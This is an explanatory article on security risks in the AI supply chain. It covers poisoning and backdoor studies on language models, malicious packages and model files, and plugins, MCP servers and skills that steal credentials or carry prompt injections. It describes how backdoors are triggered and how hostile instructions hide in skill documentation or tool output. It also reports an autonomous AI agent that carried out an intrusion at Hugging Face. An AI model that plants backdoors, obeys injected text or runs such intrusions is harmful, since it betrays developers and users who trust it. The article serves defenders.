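# Security risks of third-party plugins and synthetic data in building AI models

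## What outside components go into making a model, and how they can harm it

An AI language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. During training, a program feeds the model examples in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch until the model's output resembles the examples. Few developers make everything that goes into this process. They download software, datasets and finished models, pay for other companies' models to write training examples, and connect the result to outside services. A *third-party component* is any code, plugin, model, adapter, dataset or service that goes into building or running a model and that the model's developer did not make. Anyone who controls or breaks into such a component gains some influence over the model.

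Many organisations could not list the components they depend on. In the workshop behind Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The group was small (18 people from 13 organisations filled in the survey), but it included people from finance, defence and technology.

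### From base model to working agent

Most projects start from a *base model*, which someone else has already trained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Most firms can't afford this first stage, called pretraining. Well-funded companies use base models too. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how the software company Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Cursor pretrained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company confirmed the base model's origin after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Those users wanted *provenance*, a checkable record of where a component came from and how its makers produced it.

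Developers also need training data, which they can collect, buy or have a model write. Data written by a model is called *synthetic data*. The model that writes it is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on it is the *student*. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, are often trained on *traces*, which are records of what an agent saw and did during a task. The data passes through more outside software before it reaches the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) lists web crawlers, sorting tools, storage systems and the containers in which training runs as possible weak points.

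*Fine-tuning* then trains the base model further on a smaller set of examples of the task it will perform. The developer writes a short script, and a framework such as PyTorch runs the training, along with the packages it depends on. Fine-tuning can leave the base weights unchanged and produce an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights (often of a type called LoRA) that changes how the base model behaves. Developers can also download ready-made adapters. Anyone can upload one to a public repository, as *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) points out, and users routinely choose them by their published benchmark scores.

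Before release, the developer tests the model, usually with question sets and scoring code that also come from third parties. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance issued with agencies of seven other countries, warns that comparing a model against reference data is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data too.

Deployment adds plugins and the software that serves the model to users. A *plugin* is an add-on that gives an AI system or its tools a new ability. Here the term includes connectors, extensions and skills. A *skill* is a packaged set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows.

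Developers also save data from deployment, such as text that customers type or plugins return, and train on it, sometimes months later. Plexal and the Oxford centre show this in their map of the supply chain as a feedback loop from user input to the earlier layers.

### The code route and the learning route

An outside component can harm a developer in two quite different ways.

On the *code route*, the component runs malicious or faulty code on the developer's machines. A package might copy passwords while it installs, or a data-cleaning tool might have a bug that gives an attacker access. These are ordinary software security problems, and they would be just as dangerous to a company that had never trained a model.

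On the *learning route*, the model picks up a bad behaviour from data or weights that look harmless, and no hostile program needs to run. *Data poisoning* means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Often the attacker wants a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare phrase, a name or a date. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

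A single download can carry both. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance treats malicious code in a model file separately from poisoned weights. An attacker can add code when packaging the model for distribution, and the code runs when the victim loads the file. File formats that hold weights and nothing executable guard against this. They do nothing about a backdoor in the weights, since the weights are exactly what such a format exists to deliver. (The guidance also describes malware that hides in pieces among the weights, for later reassembly. That is still the code route. The model has learned nothing.)

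The distinction matters most when the developer has to clean up. Malicious code acts only while it runs, so the attack ends once the developer has removed the package, patched the hole and changed any stolen passwords, provided that the attack left no second program behind. Training spreads the effect of poisoned examples over a vast number of weights, so the developer cannot uninstall it. The effect remains even after the developer deletes the dataset, drops the supplier and wipes every machine. The developer can retrain from clean data, go back to a copy from before the poisoning, or hope that later training removes the behaviour. The last option can fail. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted behaviour that survived three further stages of clean training.

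A compromised Python package could also silently modify training data, as the Coalition for Secure AI notes. Suppose such a package adds a few hundred lines to a dataset to plant a backdoor. A week later, a scanner flags the package, and the developer uninstalls it and closes the incident. Any model trained on the altered data by then may still have the backdoor, but nobody looks for it because they see the incident as a software problem.

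A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, would expose the change if the developer had recorded one before the package ran. It would not help if the dataset was already poisoned when it arrived. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that checksums and signatures only confirm that a file matches what its source published.

### A small firm and its customer-service agent

For example, a small firm that sells bicycles online might want an agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. It downloads a small open model. It rents a stronger model as the teacher and connects it to an order-lookup tool, a plugin from an outside vendor that takes an order number and returns the delivery status. The teacher works through 5,000 sample conversations, using the tool to look up orders, and the firm saves the traces. The firm fine-tunes the small model on them, tests the result on a public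 benchmark and a few hundred questions of its own, and puts the agent on its website with the same order-lookup tool. Every few months, it also trains the model on the agent's conversations that went well.

An outsider could interfere at seven points.

| Where | What an outsider could do | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Training packages | Run code on the firm's machines, perhaps to rewrite the training file | Code, possibly leading to learning |
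| Downloaded model | Hide code in the file, or publish weights that contain a backdoor | Code or learning |
| Sample conversations | Slip poisoned messages into the dataset they come from | Learning |
| Teacher model | Poison the teacher, so that its traces carry the behaviour to the student | Learning |
| Order-lookup tool | Run hostile code, or return text that steers the teacher while the firm is recording | Code or learning |
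| Public benchmark | Put hostile code in the scoring script, or change the questions so that a bad model passes | Code; altered questions only hide harm done elsewhere |
| Live conversations | Write messages that end up in the next round of training data | Learning |

Of these components, the order-lookup tool is the one security reviewers would most easily misjudge, because its code may be clean even when the text it returns to the teacher is harmful. If someone adds a sentence to the delivery status and the teacher follows it as an instruction, that is a *prompt injection*. In a live chat this might spoil one conversation, but here the firm records the teacher's response and trains the student to imitate it.

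Two rates measure how far such an attack gets. The *infection rate* is the share of generated training examples that contain the attacker's content, so it is 5% if 250 of the 5,000 traces contain it. The *attack success rate* is the share of tests in which the finished model does what the attacker wanted. Experiments on data poisoning give little evidence that a low infection rate guarantees a low attack success rate.

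### How little poison can be enough

Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of poisoned samples in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

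The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from the effect of a bigger model, and repeated every combination three times.

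Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents writes gibberish after the trigger. To test the attack, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of 50 already meant visibly broken prose. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in fully trained models of all four sizes. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, but the attack worked as well on the larger model.

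Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and appears without further training. The company left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for worse behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

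Fine-tuning produced similar results. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch into German on a trigger, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. However, raising the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

Planting a harmful agent behaviour took far more poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model so that, once the system date reached a chosen year, it sent the user's credentials to an attacker while also doing what the user had asked. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where these made up almost half the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned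 examples rather than their share of the data. In the bicycle firm's 5,000 traces, 750 poisoned examples would be 15%, which someone reading a random sample would have a fair chance of noticing, while the 90 in the earlier result would be less than 2%.

Adding clean data to a training set can do harm, even when the number of poisoned examples stays the same. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all as 7. The training set also held correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained classifier misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

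Their explanation is that the poisoned images alone don't show whether the shape or the patch determines the wrong label. Every 0 in the set has both, and the model tends to link the label to the shape. Clean 0s have the same shape but the correct label, so only the patch can account for the wrong one. Language models behaved the same way. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 600 examples in which requests that opened with a certain user name received archaic bird names in reply. Asked general questions under that name, the model answered like someone from the 19th century at most 10% of the time. When the training data also included 20,000 modern bird names under other user names, it did so 71.9% of the time. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data; unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. A developer who tests a suspect batch by training on it alone could therefore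 approve a batch that is dangerous in the full mixture.

It is less clear whether a backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues largely removed their German backdoor with later training. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. Safety training may also contradict a backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests. It is much less likely to include examples that contradict a backdoor that, for instance, makes a model approve refunds for customers who mention a particular street.

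The attacker also has to get the poisoned text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that text injected into a web page's comments has a 0.13% chance of reaching a pretraining dataset. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Allowing for error, they put the range at 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Anthropic argues that this kind of access, more than the number of documents, was always the attacker's main constraint. Access is much less of a constraint in an attack on the bicycle firm, because the vendor of the order-lookup tool supplies text to every trace in which the teacher looks up an order.

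## Compromised software in the training pipeline

An attacker whose code runs on the developer's machines can edit the training file directly, which is easier than getting text into it by posting comments on 190,000 web pages. Programs normally run with all the permissions of whoever started them, so a small helper package in a training script can read and change nearly everything the script can. That includes the dataset, saved copies of the model, and the access keys for cloud storage and paid AI services.

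### How outside code gets to run

Developers write most training software in Python. They download packages for it with a tool called pip, mostly from a public repository, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Some packages arrive as source code, which pip prepares by running the package's build script. Malicious code in that script runs during installation, before the developer has used the package.

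Packages that arrive ready-built skip this step. Their code runs when a program imports (loads) the package, because Python executes the files it imports. An attacker who doesn't want to wait for an import can include a .pth start-up file among the files that pip installs. Python reads such files every time it starts and runs certain lines in them, whichever program the user launches.

The developer may never have chosen the package. Packages depend on other packages, and pip installs those too, often in the newest compatible version. Someone who installs a framework for building agents may get many packages they have never heard of.

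A data file or network message can also trigger an attacker's code if the program reading it treats part of the content as instructions. This can happen even when all the software the developer installed is legitimate. In AI projects, the cause has often been a file format called pickle.

### Model files and the pickle format

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save an object to a file and rebuild it later. A pickle file is a list of short instructions that the loader carries out in order. Some supply data, such as a number or a block of weights. Others make Python find a named function and call it, because Python can rebuild some objects only by running code. By default, the loader accepts any function named in the file, so an attacker can name one that runs operating system commands. Anyone who loads the file then runs those commands.

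PyTorch's traditional format for saved models is a compressed pickle. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models in this format on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Each file began with code that connected to a fixed internet address and gave control of the machine to whoever was at the other end.

Hugging Face checks uploads with Picklescan, which searches pickle files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. It had flagged neither model. ReversingLabs thinks the likely reason was the compression, since the uploader had used 7z instead of ZIP, the format PyTorch uses. The pickle instructions also became invalid shortly after the malicious part, so no loader could finish reading them.

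To test whether this mattered, the researchers made a harmless pickle that wrote a line of text to disk. Picklescan flagged it. They then corrupted the file near its end and scanned it again. This time Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, because it checked that the file was valid before it looked for threats. Python's loader, which doesn't validate the file first, ran the instructions in order and wrote the text to disk before it reached the corrupted part and failed.

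The two models probably harmed few people, if any. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the technique, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them because they were compressed with 7z. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report and changed Picklescan to catch threats in broken files. But Picklescan still relies on a list that has to name every function an attacker could misuse, and no single fix removes that weakness. Researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, had already found some functions missing from the list.

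Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file opens with a table that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is plain numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and cannot call functions named in the file. Some models also come with their own Python scripts, which run if the user allows it, and storing the weights as safetensors does not make those scripts safer.

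Training software also reads *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through training so that work can resume after a crash. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a malicious checkpoint could exploit a flaw in NVIDIA's model-training toolkit to run code on the machine of anyone who opened it. NVIDIA learned of the flaw in February 2026, and a public advisory followed in July with an update that fixed the flaw.

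### Flaws in tools that prepare and generate data

NVIDIA's NeMo Curator filters and cleans text for training. NVIDIA's *CVE-2025-23307* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, warns that a malicious file could inject code into any version before 25.07. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10 and listed data tampering among the possible consequences. It based the score on an attacker who already has some access to the machine, so the flaw was less urgent than one that anyone on the internet could use. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency had no record of exploitation.

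Tampering at this stage would be unusually hard to spot because a cleaning tool is supposed to change the data. It deletes duplicates, strips out web code and drops whole documents. Comparing the dataset before and after would show the attacker's few hundred changes mixed in with a huge number of legitimate ones.

In July 2026, an intruder attacked Hugging Face through its data-processing software. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses. The software would run a loading script that came with a dataset, and it also evaluated part of a dataset's configuration file as code. After taking control of one processing machine, the intruder collected cloud credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole operation, and OpenAI later disclosed that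 its own models were involved, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and said it had verified that its own software packages and container images were clean.

Flaws can also spread when one project reuses another's code. Oligo Security traced one such case among *inference servers*, the programs that run a finished model and return its answers. Companies use them to serve customers, and developers who host their own teacher model use them to generate synthetic data.

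A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on several machines, that pass messages to each other. Some inference servers passed these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library that has a function for receiving Python objects, which unpickles whatever arrives. If the connection doesn't check who is sending, anyone who can reach it over the network can send a pickle that runs code on the server.

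Oligo first found this vulnerability in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, in the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang, and in Modular's Max. The vulnerable file in SGLang opened with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM, and Max's code was borrowed from both.

| Project | Response to Oligo's report |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data (October 2024) |
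| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key (May 2025) |
| Modular Max | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format (June 2025) |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes as of November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix as of November 2025 |

The dates in the last two rows come from The Hacker News (2025), which covered Oligo's findings when they appeared. SGLang's own list of adopters included xAI, Google Cloud and Cursor, which built Composer 2.

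Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max but reported no victims. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. That count doesn't show how many were vulnerable, because plenty of software uses ZeroMQ without unpickling what it receives. An attacker who takes over a vulnerable server can steal secrets and hijack computing power, as Oligo notes. If a developer uses that server to generate training data, the attacker can also rewrite the teacher's answers before the developer saves them.

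### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same way. A developer who rents a teacher model may route every request for synthetic data through it, so the package often runs on machines that hold keys to several AI services. It had 97 million downloads a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Attackers published malicious versions twice in 2026.

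The March attack began when a criminal group known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a scanner that developers use to look for security flaws in their code. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy as a safety check. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how the scanner gave the attackers what they needed for the attack.

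LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so the build system picked up the tampered one. All the build steps shared one environment, where the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases were stored as ordinary settings. The scanner could therefore read these passwords, although it did not need them.

On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a user who checked it before installing would have found nothing wrong. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the hostile code in 1.82.7 was in the proxy server module and ran when a program imported that module, while 1.82.8 also had a .pth start-up file that made the hostile code run whenever Python started.

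The code searched the machine for passwords and keys to cloud accounts, databases and other computers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, while the security group Red Sky Alliance says it took about three hours. LiteLLM told users to check anything installed over a longer period, up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. Those at risk included people who had not installed LiteLLM directly but got it through an agent framework or another package. Users of the official container image, a ready-made bundle of the server and everything it needs, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its packages.

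### The breach at Mercor

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At the end of March it became the first organisation to confirm a breach through LiteLLM, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

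In Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the company told affected specialists that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The malicious packages had been on PyPI for a few hours at most, but the access lasted nearly a week. Withdrawing a package does nothing to passwords it has already stolen, which work until their owner cancels them. (The notice calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which is a description of Trivy.)

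Accounts of the damage vary. The Next Web reported that, according to the hackers and court filings, about four terabytes of data were stolen, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a user database, and recordings of interviews and identity checks. According to a lawsuit, more than 40,000 people were affected. Mercor (2026), announcing the end of its investigation in June, said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information. Both claims could be true, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

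The AI companies also worried that the intruder might have learned how they train their models. Fortune mentioned unconfirmed reports that some clients' datasets and details of their secret projects had leaked. Meta paused its work with Mercor, as a Meta spokesman confirmed in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI investigated but continued its current projects. Mercor later said that the effect on customer information was very limited, because many customers do the work on their own platforms, and that all the frontier labs had since increased their business with it. No outside investigator has published findings confirming Mercor's claims.

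Mercor's public statements cover what the intruder took, but not whether the intruder could also have changed the training data on those systems or whether anyone compared that data with earlier copies. There is no sign that the intruder changed any data, but the theft alone could help a later poisoning attack, because someone who has seen how a company selects and labels its data knows what a poisoned example must look like to be accepted.

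### LiteLLM in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM moved to separate the steps of its build, replace permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones, and sign its releases so users could confirm their origin. The October attackers got around these defences by taking over the account that controlled them. Wang (2026) reconstructs how they did this in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

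On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform, where the company ran AI agents, in a public code repository. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the agent platform. The company had given the platform an access token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code, which is hosted on GitHub. A token with narrow permissions for a dedicated account would have been enough, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's permissions. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it required no second proof of identity before sensitive changes.

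The attacker used the owner's token to run jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two senior engineers. The attacker then tried to make LiteLLM's release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked an attempt to get this change approved in the normal way, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

The remaining safeguard was that a release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to get bug fixes out faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Wang adds that the attacker could have removed the requirement anyway with the owner's token, though someone would have been more likely to notice.

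LiteLLM's own release system then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The malicious packages in March had bypassed that system, so someone who compared them with the official process could have seen that they hadn't come from it. The October release did come from LiteLLM, and checking its signature would only have confirmed that. The official container images, which had been safe in March, were also malicious. LiteLLM found out shortly before 13:00. PyPI froze the package at 13:23, and the last container images had been removed by 14:20.

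Microsoft's analysis, summarised in Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026), found that this version also ran whenever Python started. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reported on the day that it stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys to AI services. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was checking which AI models stolen Amazon cloud accounts could use. The security company Wiz identified this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on someone else's account at the owner's expense.

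Martin reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. This isn't a count of victims, because an automated build system can download the same package many times a day and a machine without internet access would have sent nothing back. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through version 1.107.0. Nobody had identified the attacker either, although Australian police had charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

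### What an intruder could change

Training data is the easiest target for someone who wants to influence a model. The poisoned examples need to take up a few megabytes at most, and a program that can write to the dataset can add them in seconds. LiteLLM handles the teacher model's replies as they come in, so a compromised copy could alter some of them before they are saved, without needing to modify the dataset file itself.

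Changing the weights directly takes more work. The attacker needs a copy of the original model and enough computing power to train a backdoor into it, and then has to swap the altered version for the developer's file. The files can be hundreds of gigabytes, so moving them in and out is slow and easy to notice. A checksum recorded when training finished would also expose the swap.

Another weak point in reinforcement learning is the reward code, which scores each of the model's attempts at a task. Suppose a model learning to write software earns points when its code passes a set of tests. An intruder could change a few lines of the reward code so that programs with a particular security hole score slightly higher, and the model would learn to write programs with that hole. Reviewing the training tasks would not reveal the attack, because the intruder would have changed only the scoring.

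The attackers in these cases stole credentials. A stolen key to a storage account may allow writing as well as reading, so an attacker could use it to alter datasets and checkpoints long after the malicious package is gone. A stolen publishing key lets an attacker target other people's machines, which is how the tampering with Trivy led to the compromise of LiteLLM and then Mercor.

No public account of these incidents describes altered weights or a model that learned something an intruder planted. The LiteLLM attackers went after credentials, and money seems a sufficient motive. Attackers can sell stolen keys and data quickly, but they profit from a backdoor only if the victim finishes training the model, releases it and uses it in a way the attackers can exploit.

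The lack of known cases of altered training data is weaker evidence than it looks, because victims have mostly investigated what was stolen. Companies can find out from their logs which files an intruder downloaded, and the law often requires them to tell the people affected. Checking a dataset for a few hundred changed lines is harder, because it requires a trusted earlier copy. In March, LiteLLM told users to change every password, look for the start-up file, find out where the bad versions had run and pin the package to a safe version. That is sensible advice about a program that steals passwords, but a developer who followed all of it would still not have checked the datasets that those passwords could open.

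## Plugins, connectors and skills for AI agents

A programmer who uses LiteLLM decides when to call it and writes the code that handles the reply, whereas an agent's model chooses when to call a plugin, reads the output and acts on it. A malicious plugin can therefore influence the model through text, in addition to doing everything a malicious package can.

### How an agent uses a plugin

A language model produces only text. The program around it, the *agent framework*, looks for requests in that text and carries them out. It also assembles the model's *context*, which is everything the model can read at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the user's request and a record of the task so far.

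Many plugins work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Such a plugin is a program called an MCP server, which may run on the user's computer or elsewhere. An agent would use an email plugin like this:

1. The framework asks the server what it offers. The server replies with the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs, such as an address and a message.
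2. The framework copies all of this into the context.
3. When the user asks for an email, the model writes a request that names the tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The framework passes the request to the server, and the server's code sends the email.
5. The server returns a result, such as a confirmation, and the framework adds it to the context for the model to read.

Skills depend more heavily on text. According to Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, a coding agent's framework searches the available skills for any whose description fits the task, then adds their documentation to the context. The documentation often includes sample code, which the agent copies or adapts when it writes its own, and nothing checks the content at any step.

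Many coding agents are editor extensions, which add features to a code editor such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). An extension is ordinary software that starts with the editor, so its code can run before the user asks the model for anything.

Harm can enter through a plugin's description, its code or the output it returns. Qu and colleagues give an example of a slide-editing skill whose description contains one extra instruction, to back up every document using a script included with the skill. The script sends the document to the attacker.

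A plugin can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with it. For example, in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disclosed a flaw in the software behind its coding plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, the plugin could run commands from the project's configuration files.

A plugin's output can carry a prompt injection because plugins fetch text that other people wrote, as with the bicycle firm's order-lookup tool. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes two coding tools that could run common search commands without asking the user. If a command opened a malicious file during a chat, text in the file could steer the agent, and invisible characters could hide that text from the user. Reviewers can read a plugin's description and scan its code before installing it, but its output doesn't exist until the agent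 calls the plugin, and may differ with each call.

### Why a plugin can do what its user can

Like any other program, an email plugin on a developer's laptop runs with the developer's permissions. It can usually read the developer's files and saved passwords too, though it needs neither to send email. Koi, a security company, points out that MCP servers run with the same privileges as the assistant that uses them, yet companies tend to leave them out of their software inventories and supplier checks. (Koi sells a product for this problem.)

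To connect a plugin to an online service, the user approves the connection once, and the service issues an access token, a long string that the plugin presents in place of a password. The plugin can then use the token while the user is away, and so can anyone who steals it.

A plugin can cause harm through an agent's other tools even when its own access is restricted. For example, a weather plugin with no access to files can return text that leads the agent to open files with another tool. The agent's permissions then limit the damage.

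The data thefts through Drift in August 2025 show how much access one plugin's tokens can give. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for business websites. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens for these connections, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott.

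The attackers used the tokens from about 8 August until at least 18 August to copy data out of customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Every request came with a valid token for a connection the customer had approved, so the attackers did not have to alter Drift's code or find a flaw in Salesforce. Paganini (2025) reports in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* that the attackers were after further credentials, such as keys to Amazon cloud accounts. Wiz notes that they also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes that had a Drift email connection.

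On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Its notice did not mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers learned of the theft from Google six days later.

### Two tampered plugins in 2025

A month before the Drift thefts became public, an attacker tampered with the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. AWS (2025) explains that the attacker obtained an access token and used it to change the extension's public source code. Amazon's release process then automatically included the changes in version 1.84.0.

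The added code ran when the editor loaded the extension. It was supposed to call a second AI agent, Amazon Q's command-line tool, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the commands for that agent were intended to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The design was unusual because the extension's code left the deletion to an agent that already had the user's permissions.

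The tampering affected a single release, but that release passed Amazon's own checks, and only the attacker's syntax error protected the people who installed it, by stopping the call from working. AWS found no damage to customers' systems. It revoked the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. AWS first acknowledged the incident on 23 July. According to BeyondMachines, the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media, hoping to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater".

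The malicious plugin postmark-mcp was a working email tool with one harmful line of code added. Postmark, a service for sending automated email, had published the code for its own MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. On 15 September 2025 someone else uploaded a copy to npm under the same name. Version 1.0.16, released two days later, added the line, which sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the uploader's address.

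Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report of the discovery to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release. The uploader deleted the package when Koi contacted them, but copies already installed kept forwarding email until users removed them.

The familiar name and the uploader's record of 31 other packages probably did more to earn trust than the package's release history. Postmark says the uploader "built trust over 15 versions" before adding the line, and Koi's account is similar, but the dates in The Hacker News (2025) leave only two days for all 15 versions, which is hardly long enough to earn a reputation.

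The amount of stolen email is unknown. The package was downloaded 1,643 times. Koi suggested that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through it, but this relied on guesses that a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails. An agent using the plugin could not have noticed the theft, because the server added the blind copy between receiving the model's normal request and returning a normal confirmation.

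### Skills that hide what they do

In August 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs described a similar trick on skills.sh, a public registry of skills owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers cloned existing skills under names that looked like the originals. The clones were harmless at first, so anyone who reviewed them then would have found nothing wrong. After the clones had gained many downloads, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys and send them out.

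One family of malicious skills reached more than 1.7 million installs, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. That figure counts repeat installs by the same person, and Zenity, which found the skills, could not say how many people the attackers had robbed. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that someone was holding for future use. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but users had to delete installed copies themselves.

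A model may refuse an explicit instruction to collect passwords, so in an April 2026 experiment, Qu and colleagues hid the malicious steps in the sample code and configuration templates in a skill's documentation. In one example, a function that extracts text from a PDF also sends the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords, to an outside server. The extraction still works, and the function suppresses any error from the theft.

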